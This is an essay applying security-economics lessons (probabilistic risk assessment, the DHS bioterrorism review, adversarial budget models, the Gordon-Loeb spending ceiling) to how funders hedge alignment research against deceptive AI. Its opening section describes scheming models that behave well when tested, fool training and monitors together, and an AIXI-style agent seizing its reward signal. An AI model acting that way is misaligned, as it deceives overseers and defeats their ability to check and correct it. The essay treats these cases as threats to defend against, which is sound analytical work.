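# Budgeting against intelligent adversaries: what security spending can teach about hedging alignment research against deceptive AI

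## How does defending against an adversary differ from guarding against chance?

Reliability engineering tries to keep systems working despite chance faults, such as a worn bearing, a lightning strike on a power line or a tired operator pressing the wrong button. Security engineering tries to protect systems from people who want them to fail and look for ways to make that happen. The two disciplines buy many of the same things, such as inspections, alarms and spare equipment, and an organisation may well fund both from one budget. But the calculation an engineer uses to decide how much to spend guarding against worn bearings can give badly wrong answers for theft.

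A fault is a failure that nobody chose, while an attack is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave. The computer scientist Fred Schneider (2007), in a draft chapter of a textbook on computer security, traces faults to unintentional causes such as earthquakes, thunderstorms, stray alpha particles striking a chip, poorly trained operators, and programs too complex for their developers' skill. Attacks come from people with motives, which grow stronger with the value of what a system holds. Unlike lightning, an adversary can learn about a defence and choose actions in response to it. A burglar, for example, may well pick a house because its lock is broken.

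### Two ways to draw up a budget

A reliability budget starts from failure rates. Seth Guikema's chapter in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats* (edited by Vicki Bier and Naceur Azaiez, 2009) gives the usual definition of reliability as the probability that a system operates successfully under specified conditions for a defined period. Engineers estimate that probability from tests and repair records. They raise it with redundancy, such as a second pump that starts when the first one stops, or with safety margins, such as a beam that can carry more than the heaviest load they expect. They stop when the next improvement would cost more than it saves.

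Probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, applies the same thinking to a whole plant or network. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, assign each a probability, trace the ways in which the safeguards could hold or fail, and multiply the probability of each outcome by its consequences to get an expected loss. If a plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that would cost $50 million, its expected loss is $50,000 a year, and a safeguard that halves the chance is worth up to $25,000 a year. This calculation is useful because accidents do not adapt to the spending, so money spent on the valves, for example, does not make the pumps fail more often.

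A security budget starts from a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want and what they are able to do. Schneider puts this step before any design work, since a team that builds defences first may end up protected against the wrong adversary. In *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues (2004) likewise want the design of defences for Internet systems to begin with a realistic assessment of the adversary's capabilities. Schneider's list of threats, adapted from a US Defense Science Board task force, runs from people who blunder in out of curiosity, through disgruntled employees and organised crime, to states intent on overthrowing a government. Much of an organisation's spending depends on which of these threats it expects to face. It can leave alone a weakness that none of its likely attackers could exploit, though Schneider warns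 that this is a gamble, because people keep inventing new attacks. He also points out that an attack may be expensive to devise but almost free to repeat once somebody has packaged it for others. Ten years without a particular attack may therefore be a poor guide to whether it will happen next month.

After describing the attacker, the engineer asks what that attacker would do on seeing the defence, and spends to counter it. Bier and Abhichandani (2003), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Defense of Simple Series and Parallel Systems*, call this a problem of game theory rather than decision theory. Decision theory, as they use the term, concerns choices whose results depend on chance. In game theory the results also depend on another person's choices, so the defender looks for the best defence against the best attack, while the attacker does the reverse.

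A design that protects well against chance can still fail against an adversary. *Programming Satan's Computer*, a mid-1990s paper by Anderson and Needham, describes a British bank that wanted customers to be able to withdraw cash while its mainframes were busy overnight. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote the result on the card's magnetic strip, where an offline machine could check it, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A man with a card-encoding machine found that he could put someone else's account number on his own card, type his own PIN and empty that person's account. He taught the trick to others, at least two criminal trials followed, and the bank had to move to fully online processing. The design had been fine against chance, because a scratched or demagnetised strip will practically never turn into a valid card for a stranger's account. Records of card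 failures would therefore have given the bank no reason to spend money on fixing the flaw.

### Two checks that each miss one fault in a hundred

Suppose a factory inspects every part twice, and each inspection misses 1% of defective parts. If the misses are independent, meaning that a defective part missed by one inspection is no more likely than any other to be missed by the next, the chance that a defective part passes both is 0.01%. Out of 10,000 defective parts, the first inspection misses 100 and the second catches 99 of those. If each missed defect costs $1,000, one inspection leaves a loss of $100,000 and two leave a loss of $1,000, so the second inspection is worth up to $99,000. A third inspection of the same quality would save only $990 more, so most factories would probably not add one.

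Now suppose a dishonest supplier, rather than chance, causes the defects. He has learned that neither inspection checks inside welds, so he hides every defect in a weld, and both inspections pass every part he sends. The 1% figure was an accurate average for accidental defects, but his are deliberate. Against him, the second inspection adds no protection, and neither would a third that also ignored welds.

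How much the blind spots overlap makes a great difference to chance faults and none at all to an attacker who has found the overlap:

| Overlap between the two inspections' blind spots | Chance defects that pass both, out of 10,000 | Defects that pass both, out of 10,000, from an attacker who has found the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1 | 10,000 |
| Shared blind spot for 0.1% of defects, other misses independent | about 11 | 10,000 |
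| Identical blind spots | 100 | 10,000 |

Reliability engineers know the problem in the left-hand column as common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. They guard against it by, for example, putting the backup generator where a flood that reaches the main one cannot reach it. They can usually assume that no one is directing the flood at the spot where both generators stand. Even in the top row, which satisfies the textbook condition of independence, one kind of defect in 10,000 gets through, and someone who finds it can use it repeatedly.

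That last point assumes that an inspection which misses a certain defect today will miss it tomorrow. But some misses are random, as when an inspector's attention wanders, so the adversary has no pattern to discover and must rely on luck, with one chance in 10,000 at each attempt. If he can keep trying without penalty, 10,000 attempts give him about a 63% chance of at least one success, so the defender benefits from penalizing failed attempts.

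The rarity of a flaw gives little protection against an adversary who can search for it. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a hypothetical program that accepts one kilobyte of input. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. Random inputs arriving at a billion a second would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds to hit one of these, which is effectively never, but an adversary who understands the program may be able to find one.

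An adversary can also defeat several copies of a safeguard together. Schneider observes that computers in separate places, joined only by narrow channels, tend to break down independently, which is why engineers trust replicas. But an attack that works on one replica will probably work on the others. Extra copies can even do harm, because each copy of a secret gives an attacker another place to steal it from. Yudkowsky gives the example of a programmer who encrypts a password file with a key hidden elsewhere on the disk, then encrypts that key with another hidden key, and so on up to seven keys. An attacker who has read the first two has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can then read the other five as well. Yudkowsky's remedy is to store only a scrambled form of the password from which nobody can recover the original, so that reading the disk no longer reveals the password.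 He still keeps fallbacks behind that main defence, but he puts removing the shared weakness first, whereas a calculation that assumed the keys would fail independently would have favoured adding an eighth.

### How the comparison reached AI safety

The best-known statement of the contrast is in *The Security Mindset*, by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2008). He wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. His example was a children's ant farm that came with a card to post to the company, which would then mail the buyer some live ants. Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card. The origin of the phrase "security mindset" is less clear; the *security mindset* page on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety writers, credits him only as an outspoken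 advocate. The idea is certainly older than his essay, since Anderson and Needham had already contrasted "Satan's computer", a network controlled by a hostile opponent, with "Murphy's", where things merely go wrong.

Several readers who commented on Schneier's essay objected that good engineers think about failure all the time, and one recalled that Henry Petroski's *To Engineer is Human* was required reading in his first year. They had a point, but a commenter named Pat Cahalan offered a version of Schneier's distinction that still holds. He said that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a side load on a building or a flood that loosens the soil, while security people study failures that somebody has arranged. He added that natural and freak occurrences are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious misuse, so in practice it is often better to listen to the engineer.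 Anyone who wants to move money from ordinary safety work to defence against an adversary has to take that difference in likelihood into account.

Writers on alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend and avoid causing harm, picked up the contrast early. In a 2012 forum post, *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, the programmer behind the Crypto++ library responded to Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and lawyer who held that computer security questions were the only useful ones to ask about advanced AI. The programmer had once held a similar view but gave it up, partly because the economics of security seemed to him to favour the attacker in every field except cryptography. MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* quoted Schneier and criticised people who proposed safe designs for asking how a solution would work instead of how it would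 fail.

The fullest early treatment is *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory pages about alignment. It argues that a bridge builder needs to find one design that stands up, while a security engineer needs a design that defeats every attack within the opponent's reach, which is harder both to achieve and to confirm. The article calls the two fields similar but not identical, because an AI system that turns out as intended is not an adversary. Its central example involves no malice. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does whatever brings it the most reward. Hutter imagined that programmers would steer it by controlling the reward signal, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that it would get more reward by seizing the signal. In Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue, the security expert draws the general lesson that the optimisation matters more than the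 adversary. A process that searches hard for some result will find the gaps in a safeguard whether or not it is hostile to the people who built it. Whether that is enough to make the comparison apt remains in dispute, and one commenter on Arbital thought the costs and benefits in AI were quite different from those in typical security work.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts severe risks partly by whether there is an adversary. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI itself, which knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes have no adversary, and Google DeepMind expects testing and other standard safety engineering to reduce their risk drastically.

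### When the evidence is behaviour

Oversight is the testing, monitoring and training by which people check and correct an AI model. Much of it relies on behavioural evidence, meaning evidence about a model's aims that comes only from what people see it do or say. Observed behaviour is good evidence for most engineered things, such as bridges, because they don't behave differently when inspected. A model might behave better if it could tell that it was being inspected, or if it assumed that it always was. Strategic deception, which many writers call scheming, is when an AI model behaves well because it expects a check, while pursuing aims that its overseers would reject. In the discussion beneath Arbital's article, a defender of the comparison raises this worry, writing that sufficiently advanced systems may masquerade as having the aim their developers trained them for.

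Suppose a funder pays for a set of tests that look for harmful behaviour, a training method that rewards good answers, and a monitor that flags bad ones. If models go wrong only by mistake, these projects back each other up, and the monitor may well catch a flaw that the tests miss. If a model is strategically deceptive and good at it, the tests find nothing, the training rewards it for appearing to behave well, and the monitor flags nothing. The clean test results will also persuade the funder that the training worked. All three projects can fail together because they all rely on behaviour that the model can fake, and a fourth project that relies on the same behaviour would add little. A clumsy deceiver will still make slips, though, and behavioural tests may catch them.

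Many people in AI safety favour defence in depth, which means stacking several imperfect protections in the hope that some hold when others fail. But techniques that all fail under the same conditions protect no better than one of them alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques across seven conditions under which techniques fail, to see how much their failures overlap.

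A deception hedge is the part of an alignment research budget that funders set aside in case models are strategically deceptive. It might fund methods that examine a model's internal workings instead of its answers, or safeguards that do not depend on the model's good intentions. Like insurance, it costs money even if the bad case never comes, and that money is not spent on catching ordinary mistakes, which may well be the more common problem.

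Laboratories and funders have to divide their money before they know which kind of AI model they will face. Security and insider-threat programmes have long made similar decisions against opponents who study the defences and choose how to get round them. These programmes have developed rules for how much to spend, where to spend it and how to tell whether the spending works. Which of those rules hold for alignment research when AI models might hide their aims and adapt to oversight, and which work only because the opponent is a human with a budget?

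## Why do failure probabilities mislead when the threat can respond?

In 2006 the United States government applied a method from reliability engineering to an intelligent adversary, and specialists argued over the result for the next five years. President George W. Bush had ordered the Department of Homeland Security in April 2004 to assess the threat of biological weapons every two years, to guide spending on research and preparedness. The department finished its first assessment on 31 January 2006, according to the National Academies, the scientific advisers it then asked to review the method.

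### A method from reactor safety

PRA took shape in the American nuclear industry in the 1970s as a way to estimate the risk of accidents too rare to produce useful statistics. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a contractor for the Department of Homeland Security, applied it to terrorism. Battelle's Richard Denning told the reviewers that the move from power plants to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward"; his slides are in the department's *Attachments to the DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008).

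The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* explains the event tree that Battelle used. An event tree starts from one event, here the start of an attack, and branches at each later step. Every branch has a probability, which may depend on the branches before it. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that scenario, which analysts then weight by the number of deaths.

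The tree had 17 steps. Some covered whether the authorities would detect or stop the attack, and others covered what the terrorists would choose, such as which of eight kinds of target or which of 28 biological agents. Experts assigned probabilities to the terrorists' choices in the same way as to everything else. The analysts ran the tree separately for each agent, with nearly 193,000 scenarios in the largest case, and ranked the 28 agents by expected deaths. They then divided each agent's expected deaths by the total for all the agents, so that the reported scores summed to 1.

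### The review and the reply

The review committee, chaired by Gregory Parnell of the US Military Academy, set out its views most fully in the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It objected mainly to how Battelle had handled the terrorists' choices. For a problem this complex, the committee wrote, the probability that an adversary picks some course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The experts had based their probabilities on past events, whereas terrorists look ahead and adjust. If scientists discovered that one of the 28 agents was far deadlier than anyone had thought, the analysts would raise their estimate of the deaths it could cause, but not the probability that terrorists would choose it. That probability would also stay the same if the United States built a defence against the agent and terrorists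 noticed.

The committee also objected to dividing by the total, because the resulting scores did not show the size of the risk. If the country acquired a cheap detector that cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, no score in the assessment would change. An official could learn from the scores which agent ranked highest but not how much any defence was worth. The assessment also contained mathematical mistakes. For repeated attacks that each escape interception with 90% probability, the department's formula gave an expected 1.25 attacks and a corrected version gave 91, but the right answer was 10. The National Research Council advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had fixed these faults.

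Department of Homeland Security officials disputed most of this in *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008). They said the intelligence analysts had thought through the terrorists' aims and options before giving their probabilities, so the numbers already allowed for an intelligent adversary. By their account, committee member Stephen Pollock had agreed at a 2007 meeting that analysts could do this. They added that the committee's proposed models assumed terrorists always knew which attack would do the most harm, though the government itself could not always predict that after a decade of modelling. A realistic model, they said, would need data on what terrorists believe about the consequences, which nobody had.

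The department admitted one mathematical error, which it called typographical, and said the results were unaffected because the error scaled the risk from every agent alike. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but it works only because the method divides by the total, a step the committee had criticised. The department had a stronger complaint about the committee's change of tone, since the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) had, as officials quoted it, called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee said its final verdict was harsher because it had since seen the full assessment. The department replied that Parnell and another key member had received copies in October 2006, months before the interim report came out.

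The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, had a different complaint about how little attention the department paid to adversaries. It said the department concentrated on high-consequence scenarios and gave little thought to what was known about terrorists' intentions and abilities. The committee's models would hardly have answered that complaint, since they assumed an attacker who wanted to do as much damage as possible.

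### Estimates that change what they estimate

Barry Ezell, an army analyst who had helped the department with its reply, argued for PRA in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2010. His co-authors included Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a centre for research on terrorism risk, and Steven Bennett, who had managed the 2006 assessment. They proposed expected consequences as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, calculated as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, times the harm done if it succeeds. They pointed out that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows at the time, and saw no fundamental difference in this respect between terrorism and natural or engineered hazards.

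Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. The National Research Council (2008) lists both men as members of the review committee, so the exchange largely continued an earlier one between the same parties. Brown and Cox first considered attackers who know the defender's estimates. Suppose the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work, and carries out the third. Any such ranking becomes wrong once the attacker knows it, because the attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening.

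Another attacker, who has little idea which attack would work, tries whichever one the defender's analysis ranks first. The ranking is then accurate because the attacker follows it, and a random order would have been just as accurate as the experts'. The same list of five attacks may therefore be entirely right or entirely wrong depending on how the attacker uses it, and the defender cannot tell which from the list.

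Both stories assume that the attacker can see the list, although the department had classified its results, and that the attacker follows an odd, fixed rule. A third example needs neither assumption. The chance of a successful attack varies from day to day, and the attacker waits until it reaches some threshold. Suppose the chance on any given day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An attacker who acts once it reaches 50% waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time, while one who holds out for 90% waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. An analyst who measured the defences on randomly chosen days would correctly report an average of 50%, but both attackers would do better than that. The probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs, depends on the attacker's patience, which the formula omits.

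Records of real attacks can mislead for a related reason. Brown and Cox invent a history in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks. A defender who could afford to guard against only one type would naturally choose A. But the attackers have two kinds of team, and they have been sending the good ones almost entirely on type A attacks:

| Team | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
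|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B attacks are about twice as likely to succeed for either kind of team. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and every attacker switches to B, these figures give an overall success rate of 49%, up from 29%, whereas the defender expected it to fall to 11%. The elite teams' 91% comes from only 11 attacks, so a real analyst would not trust it much, though ordinary teams also succeeded more often with B. The defender's records were accurate, but they reflected the attackers' past choices about which teams to send on which attacks, and those choices changed when the defences did. A clean record from an AI model that behaves differently when tested could mislead in the same way.

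### Two targets and one budget

Brown and Cox's main example does not assume that the attacker knows anything about the defender's analysis. The attacker can carry out only one of two plans, A or B. Both sides initially believe that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. A successful attack on an unprotected target kills a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one target, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or split it, which cuts them to 200,000 at either target. The attacker wants only to succeed, so he chooses the plan with the better odds.

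B has the better odds of success (60%, against 30% for A), so a simple probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) gives B an attack probability of 1 and A an attack probability of 0, and the defender spends the whole budget protecting B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and can learn nothing about A. There is a 60% chance he learns that B will work, in which case he attacks B and succeeds. Otherwise he attacks A, which works 30% of the time, so the chance of a successful attack on A is 12% (0.4 × 0.3). Protecting B alone saves 900,000 people if the attack on B succeeds and nobody if the attack on A does, for an expected 540,000 (0.6 × 900,000). Splitting the budget saves 800,000 in both cases, for an expected 576,000 (0.72 × 800,000).

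The split is better even though B is still the more likely target. Compared with protecting B alone, it loses 100,000 more lives in the 60% of cases where an attack on B succeeds, an expected loss of 60,000. It saves 800,000 more lives in the 12% of cases where an attack on A succeeds, an expected gain of 96,000. On balance, the split saves an expected 36,000 more lives.

Brown and Cox publish those two totals only for the case where the attacker can research B. I calculated the other rows below from their set-up. The last row assumes, as they do, that the attacker chooses A if he finds that both plans would work.

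| What the attacker can learn before choosing | Chance that he attacks A | Chance that he attacks B | Lives saved by protecting B alone | Lives saved by splitting the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (arithmetic) | 0 | 1 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each of A and B will work (arithmetic) | 0.3 | 0.42 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

The simple PRA gives the right advice in the top row and when the attacker's research is too weak to change his mind. Brown and Cox consider research that would move his estimate for B to either 40% or 80%, and his estimate for A to either 25% or 35%. B still looks better whatever he finds, so he attacks B, and the defender should protect it.

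In the bottom row, the advantage of splitting depends partly on which plan the attacker happens to choose when both would work. If the attacker chose B in those cases, protecting B alone would save 540,000 instead of 378,000. Splitting would still save 576,000, so its advantage would shrink from 198,000 to 36,000.

The paper's summary of these results contains slips, though none affects the comparison between protecting B and splitting the budget. Brown and Cox write that the probability of an attack on A could be 0.3, 0.4 or 1, but their own list has 0 instead of 1. They twice swap the success chances of A and B. They also say that the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can research both plans, because he then calls off the attack if neither would work. This research does lower the chance of an attack from 1 to 0.72, but the chance of a successful attack rises from 0.60 when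 he can learn nothing to 0.72, because he no longer wastes his one attempt on a plan that would fail.

### Choosing without a single set of probabilities

The defender in this example usually won't know what the attacker can find out. Brown and Cox's answer is to stop looking for one correct pair of attack probabilities and to work with an uncertainty set, meaning all the pairs that are consistent with what the defender does know. Here the set contains the three pairs in the table. The defender then works out the expected loss of each possible defence under each pair, and picks the defence whose worst result is least bad. This is the minimax rule. The expected deaths that remain after each defence, again by arithmetic from the set-up, are:

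| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker learns about B | Attacker learns about both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A alone | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Protect B alone | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Split the budget | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting has by far the least bad worst case, but it adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker turns out to know nothing. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the bad cases are, which minimax ignores. A defender willing to guess those chances could do a little better. If the attacker will either learn nothing or learn about B, splitting is better when the chance of the second exceeds 62.5%. If the attacker will either learn nothing or learn about both plans, the threshold falls to about 23%. When the defender has no idea of these chances, minimax is a reasonable way to decide,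 provided that the uncertainty set is sensible. A defender who included every conceivable attack would end up spending money to prevent attacks that nobody could carry out.

Splitting the budget works better here because half of it cuts the deaths at a target by 80%, while all of it cuts them by only 90%. With other numbers, concentrating the budget on one target could work better, and this example doesn't settle how widely to spread a budget over many sites.

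### Making the attacker choose

The committee had already proposed ways to derive the attack probabilities from a model instead of supplying them as inputs. The simplest was Parnell's Bioterrorist Decision Model, which the committee outlines in the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. It keeps the event tree but turns each step where the terrorists choose something into a decision, and the analyst assumes they take the branch with the greatest expected damage. American countermeasures and chance events keep their probabilities, because the terrorists are uncertain about them. When the defences change, the analyst updates those probabilities and runs the model again, and the terrorists' choices may change.

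Suppose that in the two-target example the attacker can now see the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible, but cannot do research. Experts give a 90% probability to an attack on B and 10% to an attack on A. Using those fixed probabilities, the analyst expects 84,000 deaths if the defender protects only B and 114,000 if the defender splits the budget, so protecting B looks better. But once B is heavily protected, attacking it would kill an expected 60,000 people, while attacking A would kill 300,000, so the attacker chooses A. If the budget is split, his best option is B, at 120,000 deaths. By holding the probabilities fixed, the analyst would pick the defence that leads to 300,000 deaths over the one that leads to 120,000.

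Brown and two colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School proposed a model with three stages. The defender makes investments too large to hide, the attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack his resources allow, and the defender then limits the damage with what those investments provided. A computer searches for the investments that leave the smallest loss after the attacker's best reply. The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win, as a cheap way to discover what the defenders have overlooked. It warned that these exercises reveal weaknesses but don't directly show how to divide money between defences.

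All of these models except red teaming are open to the department's complaint about all-knowing terrorists. The committee accepted that the three-stage model was very conservative, but thought that good managers should plan that way. It argued that if the terrorists wanted something other than the greatest possible damage, the defender would only do better than the model predicted. That is right about the size of the loss, but the money may still not have gone to the best place, because a defender who prepares for the most damaging attack may neglect a smaller one that the terrorists prefer.

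Later work has tried to relax the assumption. Rios and Rios Insua study counterterrorism using adversarial risk analysis, a framework for decisions that involve both intelligent opponents and uncertain outcomes. They include cases in which one side has private information, as Brown and Cox's attacker does after his research.

### What the defenders of PRA get right

Ezell and von Winterfeldt's case was more careful than Brown and Cox's examples might suggest. In a technical note of May 2008, which the Department of Homeland Security published with its reply, they agreed that terrorists adapt and that attack probabilities are by far the hardest part of the calculation. But they argued that comparing probabilities is easier than estimating them. An expert may have no idea how likely a radiological attack is in the next ten years and still judge it more likely than a nuclear one, because it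 is technically less difficult. They advised estimating the probabilities for the present defences and re-estimating them whenever the defences change. Von Winterfeldt had done this in a study of whether to protect airliners against shoulder-fired missiles, where he and a co-author allowed for the countermeasures' deterrent effect.

They also polled seven prominent risk and decision analysts. Five agreed that PRA and event trees were useful for terrorism. The other two, including Vicki Bier, whose game-theoretic work on defence appeared earlier, had reservations about using PRA alone and wanted to add other methods. Not all seven knew the 2006 assessment, so their answers are evidence about PRA in general. The committee was closer to this view than the quarrel suggests, since it too recommended new models "in addition to using event trees". The Department of Homeland Security eventually promised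 to adopt all the "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments.

Re-estimating the probabilities for every proposed defence would fix much of what went wrong in the examples above. An analyst who asked how the attacker would respond to heavy protection at B would have seen that he would move to A. Even an analyst who was unsure which target he would attack might have avoided the error. In the original two-target example, anyone who gave A more than a 20% chance of being attacked would have split the budget using an ordinary expected-loss calculation, without any game theory. Brown and Cox's simple PRA goes wrong partly because it treats the most likely attack as certain, which Ezell and his colleagues did not recommend.

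Re-estimating can't supply knowledge that the defender doesn't have. Ezell and Andrew Collins wrote in a letter to the journal that Brown and Cox had overlooked the "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts take terrorists' knowledge into account, and that toy examples did not prove that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that nobody can take into account what the terrorists know and the analysts don't. In the example with the elite teams, the analysts could have protected the wrong thing however hard they thought about the attackers' point of view. One toy example is enough to disprove a general claim, but it doesn't show how often real assessments go wrong in this way, and neither side offered a count.

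Brown and Cox also warned that a forecasting model's good record can mislead. The US military research agency DARPA had set a target of 80% accuracy for a system to predict political crises. The system's developers found that they could come close with a crude model that relied mainly on whether a country had been in crisis before. Such a model scores well because most countries stay as they are from one period to the next, but it misses every new conflict. An analyst who estimates attack probabilities from past attacks may likewise look accurate for years, until the attackers change their plans.

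These problems don't arise for hazards that don't react, and Brown and Cox say PRA is appropriate for earthquakes and tornadoes. PRA can also give the right answer against an attacker who has no better information than the defender and no reason to change his plan when the defences change. It can describe the current risk too. But it can mislead officials who use that description to decide where to spend, because a visible change in the defences gives the attacker a reason to reconsider his plan.

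## How much is worth spending against an attacker in total?

Brown and Cox gave their defender a fixed budget and asked only where to spend it. The best-known method for setting the budget in computer security comes from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), which concluded that a firm should spend at most about 37% of the loss it expects, and usually much less. But they assume the attacker doesn't respond to the defences. If he can see them and decide how hard to try, the best spending can be several times higher, or zero.

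### Spending when the attacker doesn't react

Suppose a firm wants to protect a customer list. Gordon and Loeb describe its position with three numbers: the probability t of an attack, the vulnerability v (the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no new protection), and the money λ that a successful attack costs the firm. They assume that the firm can't change t, so they multiply it by λ to get a single number, L. A firm that spends nothing more then has an expected loss of vL.

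Spending an amount z lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v), which Gordon and Loeb call the security breach probability function. They assume that S starts at v, falls with every further dollar but by a little less each time, and can get as close to zero as the firm likes without reaching it. The firm's net gain from spending z is:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

A firm's net benefit from security spending is largest when one more dollar cuts the expected loss by exactly one dollar. If the firm spends less than that, it passes up savings, and each dollar beyond that level saves less than a dollar.

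To get actual figures, the firm needs a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb work with two, and the simpler one, class I, is:

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

Here α and β describe how much protection the money buys. If both are 1, the first unit of spending halves the vulnerability, and two units cut it to a third. The best spending for class I is:

z = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α

If a firm has a vulnerability of 0.75 and a potential loss of 10, in thousands of dollars, and α and β are both 1, its expected loss is 7.5. The best spending is √7.5 − 1, or about 1.74, which is 23% of the expected loss. That spending lowers the chance of a breach from 75% to about 27%. The firm still expects to lose about 2.74, so its total cost, including the spending, is about 4.48.

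When β is 1, the best amount to spend never exceeds 25% of the expected loss, whatever the values of α, v and L. For other values of β, the ceiling is (β/(β+1))^(β+1), which is about 30% when β is 2 and 35% when β is 10. As β grows, the ceiling approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%.

Class II has the formula S(z, v) = v^(αz+1) and the same ceiling of 1/e, but the best level of spending first rises with vulnerability and then falls. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a loss of $400,000, the firm should spend nothing when vulnerability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. At the high end, they have in mind secrets such as a plan to sell part of the business, which so many people know that monitoring everyone would cost more than the secrecy is worth.

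### Where the 37% comes from

Gordon and Loeb showed that their rule holds for two formulas and left open whether it extended further. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that it holds whenever S is log-convex in z, meaning that each further dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Baryshnikov proved this independently. The condition is stronger than Gordon and Loeb's assumption, which was only that each dollar removes fewer percentage points of risk than the last.

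Lelarge's proof is short. Let z be the best spending and r the expected loss that remains after it. At that point the last dollar saves exactly one dollar, so it removes a fraction 1/r of the remaining loss. Log-convexity means that every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Working back from z to zero, the expected loss must therefore grow by a factor of at least e^(z/r), which gives:

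vL ≥ r × e^(z/r)

If k = z/r, the inequality becomes z ≤ vL × k × e^(−k). The quantity k × e^(−k) is largest when k is 1, where it equals 1/e, so z can't exceed vL/e. At that ceiling, a firm's spending on protection equals its remaining expected loss.

Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity. Suppose a firm can choose from several protections that each let through a fixed fraction of attacks, and the fractions multiply because the protections fail independently. A sensible firm first buys the protection that removes the largest percentage of risk per dollar, then the next best, and so on. If it can buy part of a protection, its curve is log-convex. But the dishonest supplier defeated this same assumption of independence by hiding every defect in a weld.

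Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that the ceiling fails without log-convexity. He considered threats that a firm can remove completely by spending some amount b, with S = v(1 − z/b)^k for spending up to b. As spending approaches b, each dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk, and the last one removes all of it. For some losses the best spending then reaches ((k−1)/k)^(k−1) of the expected loss, which is 44% when k is 3 and approaches 50% as k falls towards 2. Gordon and Loeb required that S never reach zero, but Willemson could meet this requirement by changing the curve only at spending levels higher than the firm would choose. For k between 1 and 2, the best spending can come close to 100% of the expected loss, though the formula then violates a smoothness condition, which Willemson thought unnecessary.

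Kjell Hausken had already found exceptions by dropping more of the original assumptions. In one of his cases, the returns on security spending first rise and then fall, as they might with an alarm system that does little until all its sensors are installed. Gordon and Loeb themselves wrote that their ceiling depends on the firm already having some security, because a fixed cost for starting from nothing would raise the share worth spending.

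The 37% rule is therefore proven only for curves of a certain shape, and there is little evidence about the shape of real ones. Willemson later discussed a Japanese study of email viruses in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*. The study favoured class II but compared it only with class I, and he pointed out that other formulas might fit much better.

### An attacker who decides how hard to try

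Gordon and Loeb said plainly that they had not modelled attackers who change strategy when a firm spends more. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, add such an attacker, adapting a Cold War model of weapons deployment that dates from around 1951. The defender moves first and spends z, which lowers the chance s that any single attempt succeeds. The attacker sees s and chooses a number of attempts y, each of which costs him c. If at least one attempt succeeds, he gains G and the defender loses L. The attempts are independent, so the chance of a breach is 1 − (1 − s)^y, and the attacker chooses y to maximise:

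G[1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy

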